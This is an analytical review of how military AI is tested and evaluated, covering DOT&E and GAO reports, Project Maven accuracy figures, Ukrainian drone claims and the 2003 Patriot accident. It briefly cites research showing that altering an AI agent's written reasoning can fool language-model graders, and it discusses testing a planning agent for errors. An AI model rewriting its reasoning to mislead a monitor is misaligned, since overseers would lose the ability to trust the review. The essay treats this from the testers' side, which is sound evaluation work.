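In one of the review's scenarios, a headquarters gives a planning agent a campaign objective. The agent divides work on supply, strikes and intelligence collection among three helpers, then combines their answers into options for the commander. It keeps information from earlier sessions and updates the options as the enemy moves.

Each helper can produce a sound answer that doesn't fit the others. In an invented example, the supply helper has fuel reaching a forward airfield on day four, the strike helper has aircraft leaving that airfield on day three, and the collection helper has drones overhead only until day two. A tester examining each helper separately would pass all three, but the combined plan would send aircraft from an airfield without fuel, with no drones left to see what they hit. Supply and operations officers might notice the clash when they talk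 to each other, but here the agent does the coordinating in their place.

Testers could start by limiting the claim to one theatre, one planning period and a fixed list of data sources. They would then run the same problem repeatedly from the same starting point, recording the steps as well as the final plan. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the dates agree in at least 95 per cent of runs, they would need 59 runs without a clash. Each new model would need its own 59 runs, and checking many such claims this way would be hard to fit into the Pentagon's 30-day limit for adopting new models.

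Some variation between runs is harmless. Identical inputs may produce different plans that are both good, as happens with human staffs. The tester needs to know whether the differences affect anything important, such as the timing of the attack or the number of aircraft at risk.

Testers could also plant an error, such as changing the supply helper's answer so that the fuel arrives two days later, and see whether the agent notices. Ordinary software offers firmer protection because it can apply a fixed rule that rejects any plan in which aircraft take off before their fuel arrives, however persuasive the agent's explanation.

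Someone still has to judge the parts of the plan that no rule covers. Reading every step of every run is slow, so testers may want to use another language model as a grader. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised such graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend these graders for exploration and for deciding what people should review first, but not for certification.

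The results would also go out of date. After a month of use, the agent's memory would hold a month of reports and its own conclusions, some of them wrong, although its version number hadn't changed. One remedy in the review is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed, occasionally give both versions a sample of live problems, and investigate when their plans diverge. A divergence may mean that the working agent has learned something true about the enemy, so a person who knows the campaign has to decide which version is right.

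## Official test reports and audits

The Air Force decided which results from its planning exercises to release. The Pentagon's test office and Congress's auditors also publish reports on military systems, and they have less reason to make those systems look good. Their reports help readers learn whether anyone tested a system, under what limits and with how many staff, but they seldom give figures for how well the AI worked.

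### The annual test report for fiscal 2025

US law requires the operational test office, known as DOT&E, to report to Congress every year on the systems it oversees. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March and covers the year to September 2025, before the war with Iran. DOT&E arranges the report by programme, so a reader looking for AI has to know which programmes use it. Maven has no entry of its own, but those that do include the MQ-25 Stingray, a Navy drone, and the Advanced Battle Management System, an Air Force command-and-control programme.

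In the summary and the chapter on test resources, DOT&E treats AI mostly as a problem for the future. It wants more staff with skills in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems. It gives no separate totals for systems that use AI. For a report that a Senate committee requested on testing the survivability of AI systems, DOT&E gives only the title and the status, "Complete".

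Programmes qualify for DOT&E's oversight if they are expensive, attract strong interest from Congress or the department, or are important in combat. Recognition software may be fairly cheap or part of a larger programme, so it could easily go without a separate evaluation.

During the year, DOT&E issued 28 evaluations of individual systems to Congress, the Secretary or the armed services. The annual report condenses them into ratings. Roughly, a system is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, suitable if troops can keep it working and use it safely, and survivable if it withstands attack, including by hackers.

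| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These totals cover every kind of equipment, so they can't show whether AI-enabled systems do better or worse than the rest. The fall in effectiveness ratings could also be due to chance. If each of 11 systems had a 53 per cent chance of an effective rating, four or fewer would be rated effective about a fifth of the time.

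DOT&E gives several reasons for the seven weaker effectiveness ratings. Some systems could not complete a main mission or were too unreliable, and others had "poor operational effectiveness in some operationally relevant conditions against intended threats and targets". That last reason is close to a definition of brittleness, and the problem appeared in operational testing, but the summary omits the names of the systems, the conditions and the size of the drop. Even a rating for a named system can be hard to interpret. If DOT&E rated a drone with recognition software as partially effective, the software might have missed targets, the radio link might have failed or the weapon might have been unreliable, and readers could not tell which from the rating alone.

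DOT&E says more about the quality of the tests. Of the 26 test efforts it assessed, it judged 16 adequate, six partially adequate and four inadequate. In ten of its 28 evaluations, it had too little data for a full assessment. Sometimes a service had sent equipment to troops before any operational test, or the version tested did not represent the one in the field. This mismatch is particularly serious for AI because developers may retrain a model after the test.

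DOT&E also approved 87 test plans, often conditionally. One common objection was that a plan covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions. Knowing about such a gap can be more useful for judging brittleness than a favourable rating. If nobody tested a system in the Arctic, no test supports a claim that it works there, and an outsider can point this out without seeing classified scores.

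Tests can also lack a realistic enemy. DOT&E reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies, and that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. Software that does well against simulated threats may therefore have been tested against only a few of the threats it would face in a war.

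DOT&E plans to rely more on data from contractors and developmental tests, and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between those tests and its own. This should expose faults while they are still cheap to fix. However, one limitation DOT&E found in 2025 was that developmental testing lacked operational context, and contractors have an interest in the results. Readers of future reports will need to know which results came from ordinary users in realistic conditions.

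### Staff cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. About 20 of the 126 were vacant. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

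GAO's June 2026 audit examined the effects of the reorganisation. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts, but it had recovered unevenly. The cyber programme had nine of its earlier ten posts, while land warfare had five of 19 and air warfare six of 14. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's work presumably included AI.

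DOT&E's oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of that fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. In other cases DOT&E decided its oversight was no longer necessary. Authorised civilian posts fell faster than the list, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost four. This is a rough measure of workload, since it leaves out military staff and contractors.

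The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The officials warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning weaknesses that no tester had recorded.

GAO described a risk but did not confirm a case in which it had happened. That is only slightly reassuring, because auditors work largely from records and interviews, which makes unrecorded faults hard to find. The cuts also make DOT&E's reports harder to compare over time, since a later report may describe fewer faults because the office assessed fewer systems.

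Programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps, get even less scrutiny. In February 2026 DOT&E's list included 15 of about 110 such programmes. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require. Military Times notes that these programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to bring them under it.

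### Guidance for testers

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force was at an early stage in testing AI and had no standard, repeatable way of doing it. They recommended putting a senior official in charge. The Pentagon has since given testers more written guidance on AI, including a manual on operational testing in 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025.

The guidebook calls for testing the data and the model as well as the finished system, and for continuing to collect evidence after the system enters service. Each stage can reveal a different fault. In a hypothetical example, a check of the data might show that a recognition model was trained without pictures of snow. A test of the model would measure how much recall falls in snow, and a test of the whole system would show whether the crew notices the problem. Someone who saw only the whole-system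 result might blame the crew for a failure caused by missing training images.

The Air Force no longer lacks written procedures, but the guidebook is only advice and the manual leaves out generative AI. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its assessment methods and tools are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. DOT&E also now has fewer people to check whether programmes follow the guidance. The guidebook is evidence of what the department considers good practice, but finding out what project teams do requires asking them.

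### Ten AI projects

For *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The audit concerned "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, or broad guidelines, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the department had signalled that staff should follow the memo, but that the memo did not have the force of a department instruction.

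Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Identifying a risk doesn't mean that the system had failed, and a careful team will identify more risks than a careless one. The four teams that reported none may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard.

Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. This is more worrying because developmental testers check a system against its requirements. If the requirements don't include monitoring, for instance, a system can meet its specification with no way to detect that its accuracy has fallen.

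Seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and the other three did not know. Distribution shift often begins only after a system enters service, so without monitoring, a targeting error may be the first sign of a problem.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports some results more favourable to the Pentagon. All ten organisations had taken at least one step towards governing their projects, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Some projects were at an early stage, when questions about deployment can reasonably remain open.

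GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. The Pentagon's AI office had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026.

A larger survey of the same kind would still leave the main question open, because it would cover management rather than accuracy. A project with an oversight board, well-chosen requirements and continuous monitoring could still produce software that misses half the launchers in fog. It is useful to know that a project is well managed, because someone is then more likely to find and fix such a fault, but this can't substitute for a recall figure.

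GAO also found weaknesses in the Pentagon's central oversight of responsible AI. The division that promotes it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. The department's responsible AI council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

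### Rules on autonomous weapons and new models

The strictest published American rules apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not require them to publish the reviews.

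The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets to an analyst falls largely outside it. Maven can therefore influence thousands of strikes without the review that a single autonomous missile might need.

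By contrast, the January 2026 strategy, which covers AI more broadly, sets the 30-day target for deploying new frontier models and lets officials waive testing rules that are based on department policy. They can't waive tests required by statute, which protects operational testing of major programmes. The protection is much weaker for fast-track programmes and software updates because their testing depends more on internal policy.

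GAO notes that the strategy tells the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. These measurements could be more useful than a count of finished test plans if they included a comparison with crews working without the software.

In June 2026 the president issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, a summary from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, also describes updated rules on oversight, testing and risk management.

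The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, Rocco notes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. An update could define human judgment more clearly or extend the reviews to targeting software, but it could also loosen them. Until a revision takes effect, the 2023 text applies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June 2026, would make the directive's reviews a legal requirement. It would also require autonomous systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt, which is one of the hardest jobs in testing. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

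### The case for speed

Hegseth has defended faster deployment. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times. In other words, the Pentagon will accept more disappointing purchases so that troops get useful equipment sooner. In January he said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months or years, and argued that moving too slowly on military AI would endanger the country more than imperfect alignment would. GAO notes that America's rivals are investing heavily in AI.

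This argument has considerable merit. If a new tool is better than what troops already have, delay keeps them using the worse one, and a model that waits two years for approval may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Faster approval would also shorten the wait for models retrained on battlefield data.

The argument's weakness is that the two kinds of risk aren't separate. A fault that testers miss during acquisition becomes a fault in operations. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often and how badly the untested system fails, and tests are the main way to find out before people get hurt. The argument is stronger for a tool that summarises reports, which a headquarters can stop using after a week with little harm, than for a system used in strikes, because a strike on the wrong building can't be undone.

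In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing, so one official is now responsible for both speed and testing. This may help testers get involved earlier. But it also gives that official a reason to accept thinner evidence when a deadline approaches, which makes DOT&E's independence more valuable.

### What Britain and Australia publish

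Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI in November 2024, in the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It tells project teams to plan testing throughout a system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Its scope is broader than that of Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons.

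Britain publishes much less about results and has no public counterpart to DOT&E's yearly count of effective and ineffective systems. The government publishes ratings of its largest defence projects, but these measure how likely each project is to be delivered successfully, on time and within budget, so a project to buy a recognition system could earn a good rating even if the software remained brittle.

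Australia's defence science agency published the technical report *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. The report, which was not official policy, offers teams a checklist, a table for recording risks and a more formal plan for larger programmes. Australia's national auditor reviews major defence projects, mainly for cost, schedule and progress towards the promised capability.

All three countries publish a fair amount about how officials are supposed to test military AI. The United States also publishes how many tests fell short and how many testers lost their posts. But no country routinely publishes a target-recognition system's recall or false-alarm rate in the conditions where its forces use the system.

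## Figures and trial results made public by officials, makers and reporters

Some accuracy figures for real military systems reach the public through officers' speeches, makers' claims and journalists' interviews, but they are usually incomplete. To interpret one, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of, under what conditions testers measured it, how well people did at the same task and who chose to release it.

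### The Air Force test of 2021

General Simpson's account of an experimental targeting program is one of the clearest public descriptions of brittleness in a military system. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor used to detect a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another used to detect several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program did well in the original conditions, but in the new ones it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

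The test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so Simpson's account doesn't show which change lowered performance. The public radar experiments make the angle a plausible cause, but the number of missiles could also matter. If the program had learned to report one missile per picture and found one out of every four, its recall would be 25 per cent, yet every detection would be correct and its high confidence justified. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong", which suggests that many of its detections were false, but he didn't define his figure.

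He also didn't disclose the program's score in the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. He didn't give the type of sensor, the number of images or a score for human analysts either. The number of images strongly affects how precise the program's score is. If the program was right on 5 of 20 images, its true rate could be from 9 to 49 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it was right on 50 of 200, the range narrows to between 19 and 32 per cent.

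The basic story is credible because an Air Force general had little to gain from exaggerating an Air Force failure. However, he chose the example to warn about training data, which he blamed for the result, so it can't show how common such failures are. He did not think the Air Force should stop developing target recognition.

The original article describes a test with a different sensor and angle, and doesn't mention any use in the field. Years later, however, Military Times wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions".

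### Project Maven's accuracy, from Somalia to Ukraine

Nearly all the public accuracy figures for Maven come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book on the programme. Reviews and interviews repeat her findings, so five articles with the same number may have only one source. Kraus considers her neutral, but notes that readers might wonder whether military sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

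| Setting | Published figure | Human score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | None | Manson's book |
| Army test, reported in October 2021 | 44% for software alone | About 85% | Army colonel in charge of the work |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | None | Manson's book |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10 to 30% before retraining | None | Manson, in an interview |
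| Army unit, reported in February 2024 | About 60% for tanks, as low as 30% in bad conditions | About 84% | Manson, for Bloomberg |
| Ukraine, "long after" deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre | None | Manson's book |

The Somali figure measures precision, which was below 50 per cent. It doesn't measure how many people and vehicles the software missed. Later reporting suggests that Maven's first models were weak rather than brittle. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that the models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself. The labels on Maven's early data were poor. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services did some of the labelling, and that they were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures.

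The software was also hard to use. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked so many objects that the analysts soon stopped using it. The Maven team then sent someone experienced with drone video to work beside them and adjust the display. During a later raid, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. A system with poor precision could therefore still be useful at times, although its recall can't be calculated from one success. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software was still labelling trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

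The 2021 figures come from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters that became Maven's main test unit. Software alone achieved 44 per cent precision and people alone about 85 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. When the software showed analysts where to look, the figure exceeded 95 per cent. The work took about an hour instead of more than five.

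The numbers are consistent if they all measure precision, even though combining a weak system with a good one produced a better result than either alone. The software narrows the analyst's search to the objects it flags, and 44 of every 100 are real targets. If the analyst keeps all 44 and mistakenly accepts two of the 56 false ones, 96 per cent of the accepted detections are real.

On that reading, the number of targets the team missed is still unknown, since the analysts may have checked only the places the software flagged. O'Callaghan also gave no sample size, terrain or weather, and he was describing his own project. According to C4ISRNET, the target in the first exercise in this series, in late 2020, was an inflatable tank in the open. If the 2021 test used equally visible targets, its results would be a poor guide to performance on hidden ones.

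Manson's reporting from the same corps appeared in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024). Soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's figure was closer to 60 per cent. Experts told her that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 per cent when there was snow or cloud in the picture, or when it was searching for a new type of object. Two months later, York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, gave the figure as 30 per cent "in snowy conditions", which presented the worst result as the normal one for snow and left out new objects. New objects matter at least as much as snow for judging brittleness, because a war is likely to produce them in any weather.

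Maven's scores of 44 per cent in 2021 and 60 per cent in 2024 may not be comparable, so they may not show that it improved. O'Callaghan was describing a search for targets across satellite imagery, while Bloomberg was describing the identification of tanks. The human scores in the two reports are nearly identical, though, which might mean that both used the same kind of test. Both Maven scores are too old to describe the software in use now.

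The best evidence of brittleness in Maven is the pair of figures from Afghanistan and the Philippines, because each score is tied to a known set of conditions. The models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the drop may be due to a mixture of new backgrounds and new targets. "Success rate" could also mean recall, precision or something else.

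Scores dropped similarly in Ukraine in early 2022, when the models struggled with snow and failed to recognise tanks. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. The Americans collected more satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes some of this retraining as happening overnight. It reports that scores then rose from their low of between 10 and 30 per cent, but not by how much. Retraining on tanks lined up along a road may have helped less with tanks hidden in a wood.

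According to the review of her book, the programme also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for Ukraine. This was probably sensible, but it can make test scores look too good. With that many candidates, some will do well on any given test by luck, so choosing the top scorers means choosing partly by luck. A fair estimate of the winners' accuracy requires testing them on pictures that weren't used in the selection.

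The last figure in the table is an error rate per unit of area. At ten false detections per square kilometre, an analyst responsible for 100 square kilometres would have 1,000 false boxes to reject. Nobody can convert this rate into precision without the number of real targets in the same area. Manson's figure also comes without a detection threshold or a human score.

### Newer figures measure speed and use

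Since 2024 officials have released many more figures about Maven, but these mostly concern how fast the system works and how much people use it. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs much of Maven's image recognition, told a 2025 conference that one targeting cell had cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). He also said that analysts had sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

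These gains could be real even if the software is inaccurate. A team that handles targets 100 times faster with the same error rate also makes mistakes 100 times faster, unless it uses some of the time saved for checking. Manson's reporting suggests that checking has become weaker. She said that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, and GZERO Media (2026) summarises her view that the ability to cross-check was "quietly eroding". Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." O'Callaghan's 95 per cent figure came from analysts who had about an hour for the whole task, so it may not apply to people working at this pace.

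A system's popularity is also weak evidence that it is reliable. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This is some evidence that it works, because people tend to abandon tools that don't, as the analysts in Somalia did. But some users may no longer have an alternative, since the Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Users may also value its maps and data feeds more than its target recognition.

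The government probably has more detailed results. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that NGA had accredited two image-analysis models, one of them from Maven, after setting formal evaluation criteria and designing a standard model card. A model card is a short document that normally describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. The accreditations show that NGA has a procedure and that two models passed it, but outsiders can't tell what passing means without the criteria and scores.

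Manson gave the most recent public judgement of accuracy, without a figure, to The Wire China in 2026. She said that the US military had been gathering images of Chinese vessels since 2023 and that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough to impress the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a demonstration, but that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

### Claims about guided drones in Ukraine

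Makers and officials in Ukraine say that AI helps drones reach their targets despite jamming. According to York, an unnamed source told CNN in 2024 that long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could hit targets "with meters of precision". By then, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries had reportedly disrupted 12 to 14 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. That figure covers the whole campaign, and only some of the drones used AI, so it can't be used as a hit rate for the software.

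Finding a refinery is also easier than most military AI tasks. A refinery is large, stays in one place and appears in satellite images taken years in advance, and people plan the drone's route. Software that can find one by matching the ground below to a stored map might still fail to recognise a camouflaged launcher.

Attacks on vehicles and other small targets near the front rely more on automatic terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch after an operator has chosen the target. This guidance should help because jamming often cuts the operator's link just as the drone gets close. Comparisons of hit rates with and without it depend heavily on which drones count as attempts. If an army launched 100 drones of each kind and lost 40 of each on the way, each kind would have 100 attempts if every launch counted, but 60 if the drones lost on the way were excluded.

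| | Ordinary drones | Drones with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100 |
| Reached the target area | 60 | 60 |
| Hit the target | 20 | 48 |
| Hits as a share of launches | 20% | 48% |
| Hits as a share of those that reached the area | 33% | 80% |

By either measure, guidance multiplies the hit rate by 2.4. A maker could use two true figures to suggest a fourfold improvement, by comparing 80 per cent for its own product on one measure with 20 per cent for ordinary drones on the other. The comparison would also be unfair if the army gave the guided drones to its best crews or saved them for clear days. The hit rate depends, too, on what counts as a hit, since a drone can strike a tank without disabling it, or strike a decoy.

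These hit rates measure how well a person and a machine perform together. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said a human operator made the final decision to strike. If the operator also picks the target, a high hit rate shows that the software can follow that target, which is much easier than finding the right one by itself.

### Trials of American drones and boats

American attempts to make drones find their own targets have gone less well, according to Manson, who told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". The plan was to train Maven's software on images of Chinese ships and install it on drones from several makers. Each make of drone needed its own integration, the algorithms arrived late and parts of the bureaucracy fought one another.

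The makers replied that they didn't need Maven's software because their own worked well. Manson understands that the makers' versions had trained on much less data, which is a reason to doubt their claim, though more data doesn't guarantee a better model. Neither side has published scores from a common test. "Not successful" could therefore mean that the software recognised ships badly, which would be evidence of brittleness, or that it recognised them well but was never installed on the drones, which would not be.

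On small drone boats, spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a vessel. Some boats had only one camera, and Manson pointed out that a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable. She gave no figures for how often tracking failed or how rough the sea was.

She also describes a trial in which a boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the boat towing it and headed towards the captain in the water. The testers stopped and introduced new safety procedures. A target-recognition score would not have predicted this dangerous failure of control.

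Reports of failed trials need the same caution as makers' reports of success. Trials are meant to find faults, and reporters hear about a capsized boat more readily than about 50 uneventful runs. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from one accident without knowing the total number of runs.

Defenders of these weapons argue that errors matter less at sea. A missile that misses a ship usually hits water, and in wartime a military could warn civilian vessels to leave a defined area, then treat any that remained as hostile. The statistics partly support them, because precision rises when most vessels in an area are enemy ships. But the argument depends on civilians receiving the warning and being able to leave, and Manson notes that the attackers' own ships would also be at risk.

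### The comparison with human error

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, argues more broadly in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) that the technology is mature, that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, and that the main obstacles are institutional. Analysts can't keep up with the imagery, so without the software, imperfect as it is, many images would go unexamined. She wants software to search first and people to judge what it finds, much as some hospitals use AI for a first pass over medical scans.

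An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before an American drone strike. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, the software detected him in less than a second, according to the review of Manson's book. Kraus recounts a stronger claim by a member of the team, who said of mistaken attacks on friendly forces that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

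The published numbers contradict that claim, at least for the software of the time. People beat the software by about 41 points in the 2021 test and 24 points in the 2024 report. The shepherd is a single case selected afterwards, and the account doesn't mention how many false alarms the software raised on the same video. Pierson writes that models sometimes outperform people at detection, but gives no accuracy figures. She also acknowledges that targeting requires finer distinctions than other analysis, such as telling a T-72 from a newer T-90, and that the labelled pictures for this are hard to get.

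The evidence supports her proposed division of labour better than it supports the idea that software is superior. Commanders need to know how people with software compare with people alone, and in O'Callaghan's test those with software did better, by about 95 per cent to 85.

Even this comparison is hard to make fairly. Manson says that the early Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The later human scores of 84 and 85 per cent are not broken down by weather or terrain. Soldiers presumably also do worse in snow and cloud, so comparing their 84 per cent with Maven's 30 per cent in snow exaggerates the gap. The time allowed also matters, since an analyst who scores 85 per cent with five hours to search might score far less with five minutes, and software might then be the better choice.

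Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors are shared. If ten analysts each misidentify 15 per cent of vehicles, they will often disagree, which gives them a chance to correct one another. Ten copies of the same model will all make the same mistake on the same picture, so a disguise that works against one copy will work against the rest.

Battlefield results haven't settled the question. Maven played no part in the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, but some of its supporters believe better software would have prevented it. Shabibi reports that harm to civilians rose after the US military introduced Maven in Somalia. But nobody can rerun the Kabul strike with different software, and the rise in Somalia could have come from more strikes or looser rules. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so researchers can't compare those strikes with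 others.

The defenders' claim that these systems improve quickly is better supported. Maven's platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, according to Bloomberg, and its detection scores recovered after retraining. Pierson argues that the Pentagon causes some of the brittleness critics complain about by routinely approving fixed versions of models, which go out of date while the enemy adapts. Manson was more cautious when she told Burnett and Kelly (2026) about a claim that the military can rein in the software's errors "rather well", as she thought this needed continual testing.

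Improvement in one place hasn't reliably carried over to the next. Maven improved in the desert and then failed in the Philippines, and models from both places failed in Ukraine. Each time, the military needed new pictures to fix the problem. Iran may have been an easier case because much of the US military's imagery comes from the Middle East, so the low scores from Ukraine shouldn't be applied to it directly. The Americans have tried to collect pictures in advance for a war over Taiwan, but they can't photograph equipment that China has kept hidden.

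## Accident investigations: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

Accident investigators try to explain why a system failed in a particular case, which a hit rate can't show. They can examine wreckage, recover data and interview the people involved, so they sometimes find faults that testers missed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter. In February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, which Maven had reportedly recommended as a target. In each case the software relied on broad rules or an old record, and people had little time or information to help them catch the mistake. The public evidence does not show that a learned model misread an image in either case.

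### How a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot combines a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

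The computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria. It also used IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Crews saw the computer's classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path matched a Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

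Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The RAF's board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). One was the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

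The Tornado's IFF was also faulty. It had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

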